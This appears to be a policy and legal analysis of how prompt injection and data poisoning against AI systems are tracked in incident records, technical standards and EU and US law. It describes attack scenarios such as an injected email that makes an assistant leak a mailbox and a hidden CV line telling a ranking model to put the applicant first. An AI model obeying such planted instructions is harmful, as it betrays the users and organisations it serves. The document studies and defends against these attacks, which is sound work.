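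As of November 2026, public evidence supports about three poisoning attacks outside research. Of the systems targeted, only the chatbot Tay visibly changed. All three attacks happened before ChatGPT was released, and none involved pretraining a language model. They are good evidence that people have tried to poison deployed systems, but we can infer little from them about how often such attempts succeed.

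Searching incident reports for "poisoning" would give a higher number, because it would also find the OpenClaw skill and the NovaStealer campaign.

Huwyler describes poisoning as a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk. The records can't confirm the low frequency, since they would not include undetected backdoors.

### Why so few attacks reach a record

Reporting to the four collections is voluntary. Some laws require companies to report certain incidents to an authority, but those reports don't automatically become public. A company that voluntarily publishes an incident does most of the work of documenting it and bears the embarrassment, mainly for the benefit of others.

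A company also has to notice the attack. To catch the email theft, it would need to log what the model read and did, and someone would have to check the logs. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites a cyberattack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring. The attackers were using Anthropic's AI as a tool, not targeting it, but the case shows how much detection depends on the company that runs the model, since an outsider could not have searched Anthropic's logs.

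Companies also have legal reasons to stay quiet. In *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations, says the government must address the legal exposure that keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. He was commenting on a new US government forum for such discussions, whose charter omits its predecessor's liability protections. His point is about cyber incidents in general, but prompt injection gives companies a further reason for silence. They can usually publish the details of an ordinary flaw safely once customers have installed the fix, but prompt injection has no complete fix, so a detailed account may still help attackers months later.

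Poisoning that a developer catches early is even less likely to become public. Huwyler suggests that bias and drift are rare in his sample because companies find these failures internally and don't disclose them. A developer who finds suspicious documents in a training set might likewise remove them, train the model and disclose nothing. The developer would have no harm to report, but others who downloaded the same documents would want to know.

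Finally, even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, because nobody publishes a count of the systems exposed. Suppose the records showed 10 injection incidents among email assistants one year and 20 the next, while the number of assistants in use grew from 10,000 to 40,000. The rate would have fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but a reader without the number of assistants would see only that incidents had doubled. The count would also have to separate assistants that can send mail from those that only write summaries, because their risks are so different.

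### Plans to collect more reports

Lukas Bieringer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that future rules would require the collection of AI safety incidents, but that nobody had proposed a way to collect AI security incidents. They proposed a common set of machine-readable fields for describing attacks, with links to existing databases. Readers could then tell attacks from malfunctions without guessing from a news story. The scheme would do less about unreported attacks, since a company that fears a lawsuit will not report one just because the form is better. It appears to remain a proposal.

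MITRE's AI Incident Sharing has operated since 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through its public website, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the reports, with identifying details removed. The records use STIX, the exchange format in which MITRE also publishes ATLAS. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense says the most useful details to share are the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and the method of detection. Most public accounts, including EchoLeak's CVE record, omit the method of detection.

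Anonymity removes one reason not to report an incident, but it also means outsiders can't check the reports. MITRE was still asking for submissions in its OpenClaw report of February 2026. There are no public figures for how many reports it has received, so it is impossible to tell whether the scheme is working.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a larger system, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies in industries such as finance and health care already exchange warnings through similar centres. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office.

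The project has moved slowly and had not launched by mid-November 2026. In February, Nick Andersen of the cybersecurity agency CISA described it as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He had no launch date and said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do among themselves. In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that public discussions of a new White House task force on AI had left out CISA, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

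A different US scheme, Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). It gathers software vulnerabilities found by AI tools, checks them and helps to get them fixed. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, tells companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels, so Gold Eagle doesn't do the job of an AI-ISAC. It would cover a flaw that somebody found in an ordinary database program using an AI tool, but not the theft of an employee's mail through an injected assistant.

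The legal basis for voluntary sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share threat information with one another and with the government, and protects them from some liability for doing so. CNAS notes that the administration's plans rely heavily on the cooperation this law makes possible. EconoTimes reports that the law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

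The White House task force discussed incident reporting on 12 November, including ways for banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It has adopted no rule or new protection so far. The discussion also focused on "AI-powered" attacks, meaning those in which the attacker uses AI. A reporting scheme with this scope could miss an attack in which an outsider types a paragraph into an email by hand and steals a mailbox through the company's own AI assistant.

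## What do technical standards require?

A technical standard sets out what an organisation shall or should do, in wording that an outsider can compare with evidence. This helps a company learn which defences a customer or an auditor will expect, which it could not learn from catalogues, CVE records and incident reports on prompt injection alone. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly defines auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes behind it to undergo independent evaluation against predefined standards. For example, the main European standard on AI security requires a particular party to keep logs, which an auditor can ask to see, whereas ATLAS lists logging as an optional mitigation.

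### ETSI EN 304 223

That standard is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It has 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
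| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor behaviour |
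| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Most of the duties fall on three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. One organisation can hold several roles. With the email assistant, the vendor is a developer, and the company that installs it is the operator and probably also the custodian of its own mailboxes. The employees are end-users, the fourth group. ETSI also lists a fifth group, "affected entities", which it puzzlingly defines as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems.

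The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a "shall", which means an organisation has to meet them to claim conformity. The other 23 have only a "should", which marks a recommendation.

A provision's usefulness can depend on whether it uses "shall", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks a recommendation. Operators "shall" log system and user actions, but they only "should" analyse the logs. A company can therefore conform without ever reading its logs, and it would then miss the theft of an employee's mail.

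### The provisions on training data and untrusted input

These are the provisions that bear most directly on the two attacks, with the evidence an auditor could reasonably ask for:

| Provision | Requirement or recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-2 | Developers shall document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | The document, checked against the files from a real training run |
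| 5.2.4-2.1 | That record should include the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection | A collection log in which the auditor can look up pages chosen at random |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, operators and custodians shall check and sanitise data and inputs, and repeat this when user feedback or continuous learning leads to a revised model | Filter settings, and logs of what the filters removed at each revision |
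| 5.4.2-2 | Operators should analyse logs for anomalies, including signs of poisoning | Dated reviews, with a note of what staff did about the findings |
| 5.1.2-2 | Developers and operators shall design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Attack test results, though the provision has no pass mark |
| 5.1.2-6 | Developers and operators shall give the system only the permissions on other systems that its functions require, and assess the risk | A list of permissions with a reason for each, compared with the live settings |
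| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers should check that outputs do not give operators or end-users unintended influence over the system | A test report |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers shall tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators shall tell end-users | Copies of the notices |

The provisions on public training data are meant to help developers trace poisoned data after it has been used. ETSI acknowledges in provision 5.2.4-2 that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If someone later reports a malicious page, a developer with good records can check whether the training set included it.

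Even the recommended record, with its web address and time, doesn't show what the page contained at that moment. An attacker who controls the page could change it and later change it back. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, would let the developer check a suspect text against the one it downloaded. ETSI requires hashes for the model components that developers release but not for training documents.

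Prompt injection has much weaker coverage. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction and does not define it. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning and two privacy attacks as examples, but not prompt injection. An auditor can still treat prompt injection as an adversarial attack, which ETSI defines as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. Provision 5.2.5-4.1 seems the most relevant, but it covers only influence by operators and end-users, which leaves out an outsider who injects a prompt through a malicious email.

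The duty to disclose unresolved threats (5.1.3-2) suits prompt injection better. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, every vendor of an email assistant has an unresolved threat to disclose, and an auditor can easily check whether it did.

### Where the text came from

Nearly all of these requirements began as British government guidance. The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, and officials intended from the start to use it as the basis for an ETSI standard. A minister told Parliament that the preceding consultation had drawn 123 responses.

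Slides in NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* list the changes that followed, including a new principle on disposal and an implementation guide. John Sotiropoulos, a co-chair at OWASP, led work on the guide, so the catalogues and the standard share some contributors.

ETSI (2025) published the material in April 2025 as a technical specification, already with 13 principles and 72 provisions, and turned it into a European standard eight months later. The wording changed little. The first provision of the UK government's text, on staff training, is almost identical to ETSI's, and the European standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". On its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) page, the UK government commits to updating the Code to match ETSI's version. In January 2026 the public-sector news site Wired-Gov expected this "soon",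 but the page still listed no update in May.

Compliance with ETSI's standard is voluntary, even though the title "European Standard" may suggest that EU law backs it. Estonia's national listing for the standard has "None" in the field for related directives or regulations.

ETSI's standard also refers readers to the catalogues. It lists references under most of its principles, including ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy rather than the March 2025 edition. ETSI treats all of these as background reading, so an organisation can conform without reading any of them.

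### The draft standard prEN 18282

A second European standard, prEN 18282, is still in draft but is more closely tied to the law. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are writing it to support the cybersecurity article of the EU's AI Act. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, systems that comply with it will be legally presumed to meet that article.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the public preview of the draft, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, though developers of other systems can use it. It covers security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary network security to other standards. The main clauses follow the order of a risk assessment: describing the system's circumstances, identifying vulnerabilities and threats, deciding which risks are relevant, choosing measures, testing them and documenting everything.

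The clause on measures has a part on data poisoning, divided into prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The document also has a separate heading for "poisoning resistance testing". It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which ETSI does not. The measures for them are presumably under "Threats related to generative AI models", which takes up about a page and has no subheadings.

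CEN-CENELEC's definitions of data poisoning and indirect prompt injection overlap. Data poisoning includes tampering with data used "during inference or retrieval processes", and indirect prompt injection means instructions embedded in data that a system later processes. A malicious email that an assistant retrieves from a mailbox seems to meet both definitions, so one assessor could apply the detailed requirements on poisoning while another applies the short clause on generative AI.

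According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal. This would improve on EN 304 223 if the criteria include pass marks, or at least a fixed way of measuring. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the contents list puts "Acceptance criteria" on the same page as four other headings, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for each kind of attack. The clauses on individual attacks may contain more. The introduction also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation.

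Readers have to buy the draft to check its exact requirements. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs at least €149.80, whereas ETSI's standard and the main catalogues are free.

The enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments, opened on 7 May 2026, and the public comment periods in Germany and Lithuania ended in mid-July. A June register entry lists CEN-CENELEC's draft as "Not Published" and "Not Harmonized", with a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. A formal vote normally follows the enquiry, but under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), some AI standards can skip it after a positive enquiry, and any comments are then held for the next version. It is unclear whether this applies to prEN 18282. If it does, the overlapping definitions may remain in the published standard even if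 a commenter pointed them out in June.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and the NIST drafts

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. Its stated aim is to explain the consequences of threats and how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to ISO27001security's independent guide, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. This makes it closer to a catalogue than to EN 304 223. An auditor could use it as a checklist of threats to ask about, but would find few grounds in it for failing an organisation.

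NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. They have new names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The first, now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks made with AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later in the year. The project page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

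The second project could be more useful to auditors. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large collection of security controls that US agencies already use, and an overlay adapts those controls to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for language model assistants and two for agents. So far NIST has issued a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. Predictive systems can be poisoned, but prompt injection mostly doesn't apply to them. NIST has not yet outlined the overlays an email assistant needs.

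### Would two auditors reach the same verdict?

EN 304 223 requires developers to document public training data (5.2.4-2). A developer's file might say that the pretraining text came from one named snapshot of Common Crawl and give the download date. One auditor might pass this because it covers how the developer got the data, where it came from and what it was for. Another might want a list of the individual pages that survived filtering, because without it nobody can tell whether a reported page reached the model. That list would serve the purpose of the provision, but page addresses belong to the "should" provision underneath. She would therefore struggle to justify a fail, and both auditors would probably pass the developer.

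Accurate records of training data are weak evidence that a model is safe. A developer could log the address and collection time of every document and still have trained on 250 poisoned ones.

The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) has the opposite problem. It concerns what a buyer cares about, but two auditors could easily disagree on whether a system meets it. Suppose the developer of the email assistant tries 500 malicious emails and 10 of them work. One auditor considers a 2% success rate good for a current language model. The other objects that an attacker who sends 50 such emails would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

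Both can defend their verdicts from the text, which specifies no success rate, number of attempts or set of test attacks. The developer could also have picked easy test attacks.

The rule on permissions (5.1.2-6) is easier to check, because an auditor can compare the list of tools with the live settings. It is harder to decide what the assistant's functions require. If the vendor advertises an assistant that reads and sends mail, the permission to send is plainly necessary. A stricter auditor could argue that it isn't necessary while the assistant is summarising a stranger's message. David C's rule of limiting the model to the sender's privileges would prove the stricter auditor right, but ETSI's provision doesn't require this limit.

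These verdicts are based only on the wording. A companion document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216, may reduce the disagreements, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development.

A buyer also needs to know what an audit covered. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) explains that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers the management system and not the security of any deployed product. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise the certificate even if its assistant forwards email to strangers.

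### How exact should the wording be?

The best argument for flexible wording is that exact rules go out of date. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to write, and in that time the typical language model product went from a chatbot to an agent with tools. A 2022 requirement to block certain phrases would be useless now, and companies would still be paying auditors to check it. Systems also differ too much for one rule to fit a spam filter and an email assistant equally well. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as favouring a small number of requirements that apply across systems and sectors, with specific ones only when strictly necessary.

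Industry has a further reason to want loose wording, because detailed requirements that companies accept voluntarily could become binding a few years later. techUK, a British trade association, argued in its response to the UK proposals that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations, not prescriptive requirements. It also pointed out that an earlier voluntary code, on the security of connected products, became law after too few companies followed it.

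By contrast, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) argues that certification needs concrete, measurable norms for evaluators to apply. Without them, the verdict depends on the auditor, and a vendor can shop around for a lenient one. Loose wording can also hurt the small companies it is supposed to help, because they can't tell when they have done enough. The UK government wrote its implementation guide partly to give small companies more detail.

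The argument from change is convincing for defences but much less so for evidence. A standard could let developers choose how they resist injection and still require them to report which attacks they tried, how many times they tried each, which tools were switched on and how often the attacks worked. Auditors could then agree on the 2% even if buyers disagreed about whether to accept it. For poisoning, standards could require developers to record the web address, time and hash of each document, which they now only recommend or leave out. Developers could also add harmless marked documents to their incoming data and report how many got past the filters. This test wouldn't detect a real backdoor, and storing the records for billions of pages would cost money, but any competent auditor could repeat the test and get much the same number.

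## What does the law require, and is it more formal than the catalogues?

Laws are more formal than the catalogues in that they are binding, but they describe attacks less precisely. The ATLAS catalogue gives indirect prompt injection a number, a definition and a place in a machine-readable structure. A company that breaks a law can be fined or lose the right to sell its product, but laws describe attacks in a few words and sometimes omit one. The main example is the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, whose article on cybersecurity names data poisoning but not prompt injection.

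### What Article 15(5) covers

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit assessment (Annex III of the Act), and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). An ordinary email assistant is in neither group, so its vendor has no duties under this article. A tool that sorts job applications is in the first group and is open to much the same prompt injection attack as the email assistant, because an applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to rank her first.

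The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text. Under paragraph 5, a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

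- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data set;
- model poisoning, which manipulates "pre-trained components used in training";
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The Act therefore clearly covers poisoning, but the legal name for an attack can depend on whose system is affected. Training a language model on poisoned web pages is data poisoning for the model's developer. For a company that adapts the finished model into a CV tool, the Act calls the same attack model poisoning, because it affects a pre-trained component. NIST uses that term for direct changes to a model's parameters.

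The maker of the CV tool usually can't inspect the pretraining data. Article 25 helps a little, because it requires the maker and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. It doesn't explicitly require the agreement to cover the sources of the training data.

### Is prompt injection in it?

The argument for including prompt injection starts with the general duty of resilience, which applies whatever technique an attacker uses. The applicant is a third party, nobody authorised her to change the ranking, and her hidden line changes the output.

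Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also treat the list of attacks as open. They suggest that a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when a program with hand-written rules replaced the model. Hidden keywords might fool a rule-based CV filter, but the filter wouldn't obey a hidden instruction, so prompt injection counts as specific to AI under this test. They interpret "model flaws", which has no settled meaning in machine learning, as flaws that allow someone to exploit such vulnerabilities. A model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions would be one of these flaws.

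The argument that Article 15 does not cover prompt injection relies on the article not naming it. Prompt injection was already first on OWASP's list when legislators adopted the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended dozens of the Act's provisions in July 2026 but did not change Article 15. The closest attack the article names, the adversarial example, is also a poor match. In machine learning research, the term means an input altered to make a model misread it, but a model that obeys the hidden line has arguably read it correctly. "Confidentiality attacks" may not help either, since Nolte and colleagues take the term to mean extracting information about the training data or the model, which would leave out stolen emails. A company that faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover can reasonably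 expect the law to be clear about which attacks it must defend against.

The argument that Article 15 covers prompt injection is stronger, at least for indirect injection. The general duty would cover the CV even if the Act's list were exhaustive. The Omnibus doesn't address Article 15, but that is weak evidence of what legislators think the article covers, because the Omnibus was mainly about deadlines and simplification. The people drafting the supporting standard, prEN 18282, also seem to include prompt injection. CEN-CENELEC's abstract for the standard repeats the Act's list almost word for word, but the draft defines both kinds of injection.

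The law less clearly covers direct injection, because the attacker is often an authorised user. A recruiter who prompts the tool to ignore its limits is not obviously an "unauthorised third party".

The omission still matters in practice. A provider that ignores data poisoning has to explain why none of the measures, from prevention to control, was appropriate. But if prompt injection falls only under the general duty, the provider could argue that some resilience is enough and that it doesn't need a separate way to detect attacks.

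### How much resilience is enough?

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but gives no figure. Nolte and colleagues explain that the level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the Act accepts some remaining risk. They also note that a system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest this is because providers have less control over attackers than over their own mistakes.

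The Act therefore doesn't settle whether the tool passes if 10 out of 500 malicious CVs fool it. Providers must state in the instructions for use the level of cybersecurity they tested the system for, but they can choose how to express it. One provider could publish an attack success rate per attempt, and another could write only that it had carried out a red-team exercise.

Article 15(5) also mentions only technical solutions, although the paragraph on errors and faults requires organisational measures too. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the cybersecurity requirement implicitly includes organisational measures. For prompt injection, this affects whether a provider must have staff who read the logs or only software that creates them. CEN-CENELEC's draft goes further than the article's wording by covering both kinds of measure.

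None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III systems include AI for education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale unchanged. Vendors often replace the underlying language model, so it will matter a good deal whether that counts as a significant change.

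### The largest models and serious incidents

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them with simulated attacks, protect them with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The Omnibus did not change either date.

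Article 55 doesn't name any attacks. The recital that explains it mentions cyberattacks, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures, which would include jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the attacks in Article 15, so developers would have to guard against poisoned training data too. That seems reasonable, but recitals are not strictly binding. Article 55 also does little about the email theft. The company that built the assistant on another developer's model has no duties under the article, and the model's developer can point out that the attacker used a mail tool it didn't supply.

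Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to Jones Walker, a law firm, the deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. Whether an incident is reportable doesn't depend on its cause, so a prompt injection must be reported if its consequences are bad enough. A manipulated CV ranking would probably qualify only if it breached a rule protecting applicants' rights, such as equal treatment. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to Article 73, doesn't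 cover the separate reports that developers of the largest models make under Article 55.

It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a page from before the Omnibus, gives August 2026. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, nevertheless applies the new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 to incident reporting. The bank is probably right in practice, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see who would have to report.

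### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more immediate. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes these duties as a change from mainly voluntary information sharing to a legal requirement.

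A manufacturer must report two things. According to TechTarget, the first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one that a threat actor has used in a real attack. The second is a severe incident, which includes events that compromise sensitive data or run malicious code in a product. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the procedure:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the problem, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
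2. Within 72 hours, it sends a full notification.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month.

The manufacturer sends each report once, through a shared platform, to the national security response team of the country where it has its main establishment. That team passes it on to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. The EU's cybersecurity agency normally sees it at the same time.

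The duty also covers products already on the market, as Jones Day (2026) points out. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, adds that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, because the reporting deadline starts to run only when they become aware of one. A customer complaint or a press report is enough to make them aware. There may therefore be few reports of attacks like the email theft, which neither the victim nor the vendor may notice.

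Whether the duty applies to an AI product depends partly on how the product is sold. The law covers a product and any remote processing that the product needs and the manufacturer designed. This includes a mail program with a built-in assistant, and probably the part that runs on the manufacturer's own servers. The law often won't cover a service that people use only through a browser. Products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot are harder to classify because they work both in installed programs and in a browser. TechInformed reports that the Commission's guidance of July 2026 deals with remote processing and open-source software and contains 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, but the guidance isn't binding.

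EchoLeak would not have been reportable as an actively exploited vulnerability even under today's rules, because nobody is known to have used the flaw against a customer. Unlike CVE records, reports under this law should mostly concern real attacks, but they go to authorities, and there is no general duty to publish them.

Prompt injection also fits the procedure badly. Without a complete fix, a manufacturer could be unsure when the 14 days for the final report begin. But a "mitigating" measure also counts under the legal text, and switching off the assistant's send tool would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether a second attack with different wording exploits the same vulnerability or a new one.

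A backdoor planted through data poisoning becomes reportable as an exploited vulnerability when an attacker uses it. A developer that finds poisoned documents in its training data, but no sign that anyone has used the trigger, probably does not have to report an exploited vulnerability.

A harder problem begins in December 2027, when products must reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Taken literally, this could keep every assistant that reads email from strangers off the market, because language models are known to be capable of following injected instructions. Regulators are unlikely to read it that way, since the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. But they will have to decide whether "vulnerability" means the model's general weakness or only a specific attack that works on a specific product.

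### Frontier-AI laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

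- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

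An ordinary prompt injection, such as the email theft, isn't reportable because it injures nobody, leaves the parameters unchanged and costs far less than a billion dollars. An injection could become reportable if it made an agent carry out a cyberattack on the catastrophic scale. If it made an agent injure one person, lawyers could argue about whether the developer had lost control of the model or an attacker had merely misused it. Poisoning raises a similar question, because planted documents change the parameters without anyone breaking in, but the first category would still require a death or an injury.

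New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it has similar incident categories and a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has a frontier-AI law too, and whether it covers an incident also depends on the threshold of harm. If the law requires deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, it doesn't cover the theft of someone's email.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Would the theft of one employee's mail count? |
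|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | No, because the assistant isn't high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest models | Without undue delay | Unlikely |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | 24 hours for the first warning | Probably, if the assistant is part of a covered product |
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
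| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No |

### Precision and force compared

The four kinds of text differ in more than whether they are binding:

| | Catalogue | Vulnerability record | Technical standard | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | MITRE, NIST or OWASP, with outside contributors | Usually the vendor, as a CVE numbering authority | Members of a standards body | Legislators, then regulators and courts |
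| How exactly it defines the attack | A name and definition, often with a number and subtypes | Names one product, but may describe the attack vaguely | Defined terms and requirements, often without pass marks | A short phrase or a general duty |
| What proves compliance | Nothing, since there is no duty | Nothing, since the record only describes a flaw | Evidence that an auditor can check | Technical documents and a conformity assessment, or a report made on time |
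| How fast the text changes | Monthly for ATLAS, a year or more for the others | At any time | Several years | Several years, with guidance in between |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | Nothing directly | Loss of a certificate or contract, if one depends on it | Fines, orders to fix the product or its removal from sale |

Laws can be very precise about matters other than the attack. A 24-hour deadline or a threshold of 50 deaths is easier to check than almost anything in ATLAS.

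Huwyler describes a "language barrier" between security teams that work with ATLAS and lawyers who work with the AI Act. He complains that the main frameworks require companies to assess risks without prescribing how. For example, an engineer can use ATLAS to label the CV attack as indirect prompt injection, but a lawyer still needs to know whether the tool is high-risk, who wrote the hidden line and what harm followed. The engineer can't work out what to test from the answers to those legal questions.

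### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard connects technical detail to the law. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for one, and they draft it and put it through comment and voting. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

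The standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that its system complies. Suppose the final version of prEN 18282 required providers to test a CV tool with 500 malicious documents. A provider that ran the test and met the standard's other requirements would be presumed to have adequate cybersecurity. An authority could challenge that presumption, but it would need evidence. In practice, such a clause would do more to settle whether Article 15 covers prompt injection than any argument about "model flaws". But the standard could not extend the law, so if a court decided that Article 15 didn't cover injection, the test would only be good practice.

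Some similar documents give no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one, a planned guide to the harmonised standards that contains no requirements. ETSI's EN 304 223 is another.

The Commission originally requested the standards by April 2025. They were late, and the European Parliament and Council give this as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the cybersecurity standard isn't ready.

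Until the Commission cites a standard, a provider preparing for those dates must itself assess the risks, choose measures that reflect the state of the art, test them and describe its solutions in the technical documentation. For the CV tool, this could mean explaining how the tool handles hidden text, which attacks the provider tried and how many worked. The provider can use ATLAS, OWASP's list or prEN 18282 as evidence of the state of the art, but none of them gives it a presumption of conformity.

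Providers have other routes to compliance. The Commission can adopt its own common specifications, which also create a presumption of conformity. Under a paragraph the Omnibus added to Article 42, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply to digital products generally, so a provider could take this route without applying any standard written for prompt injection.

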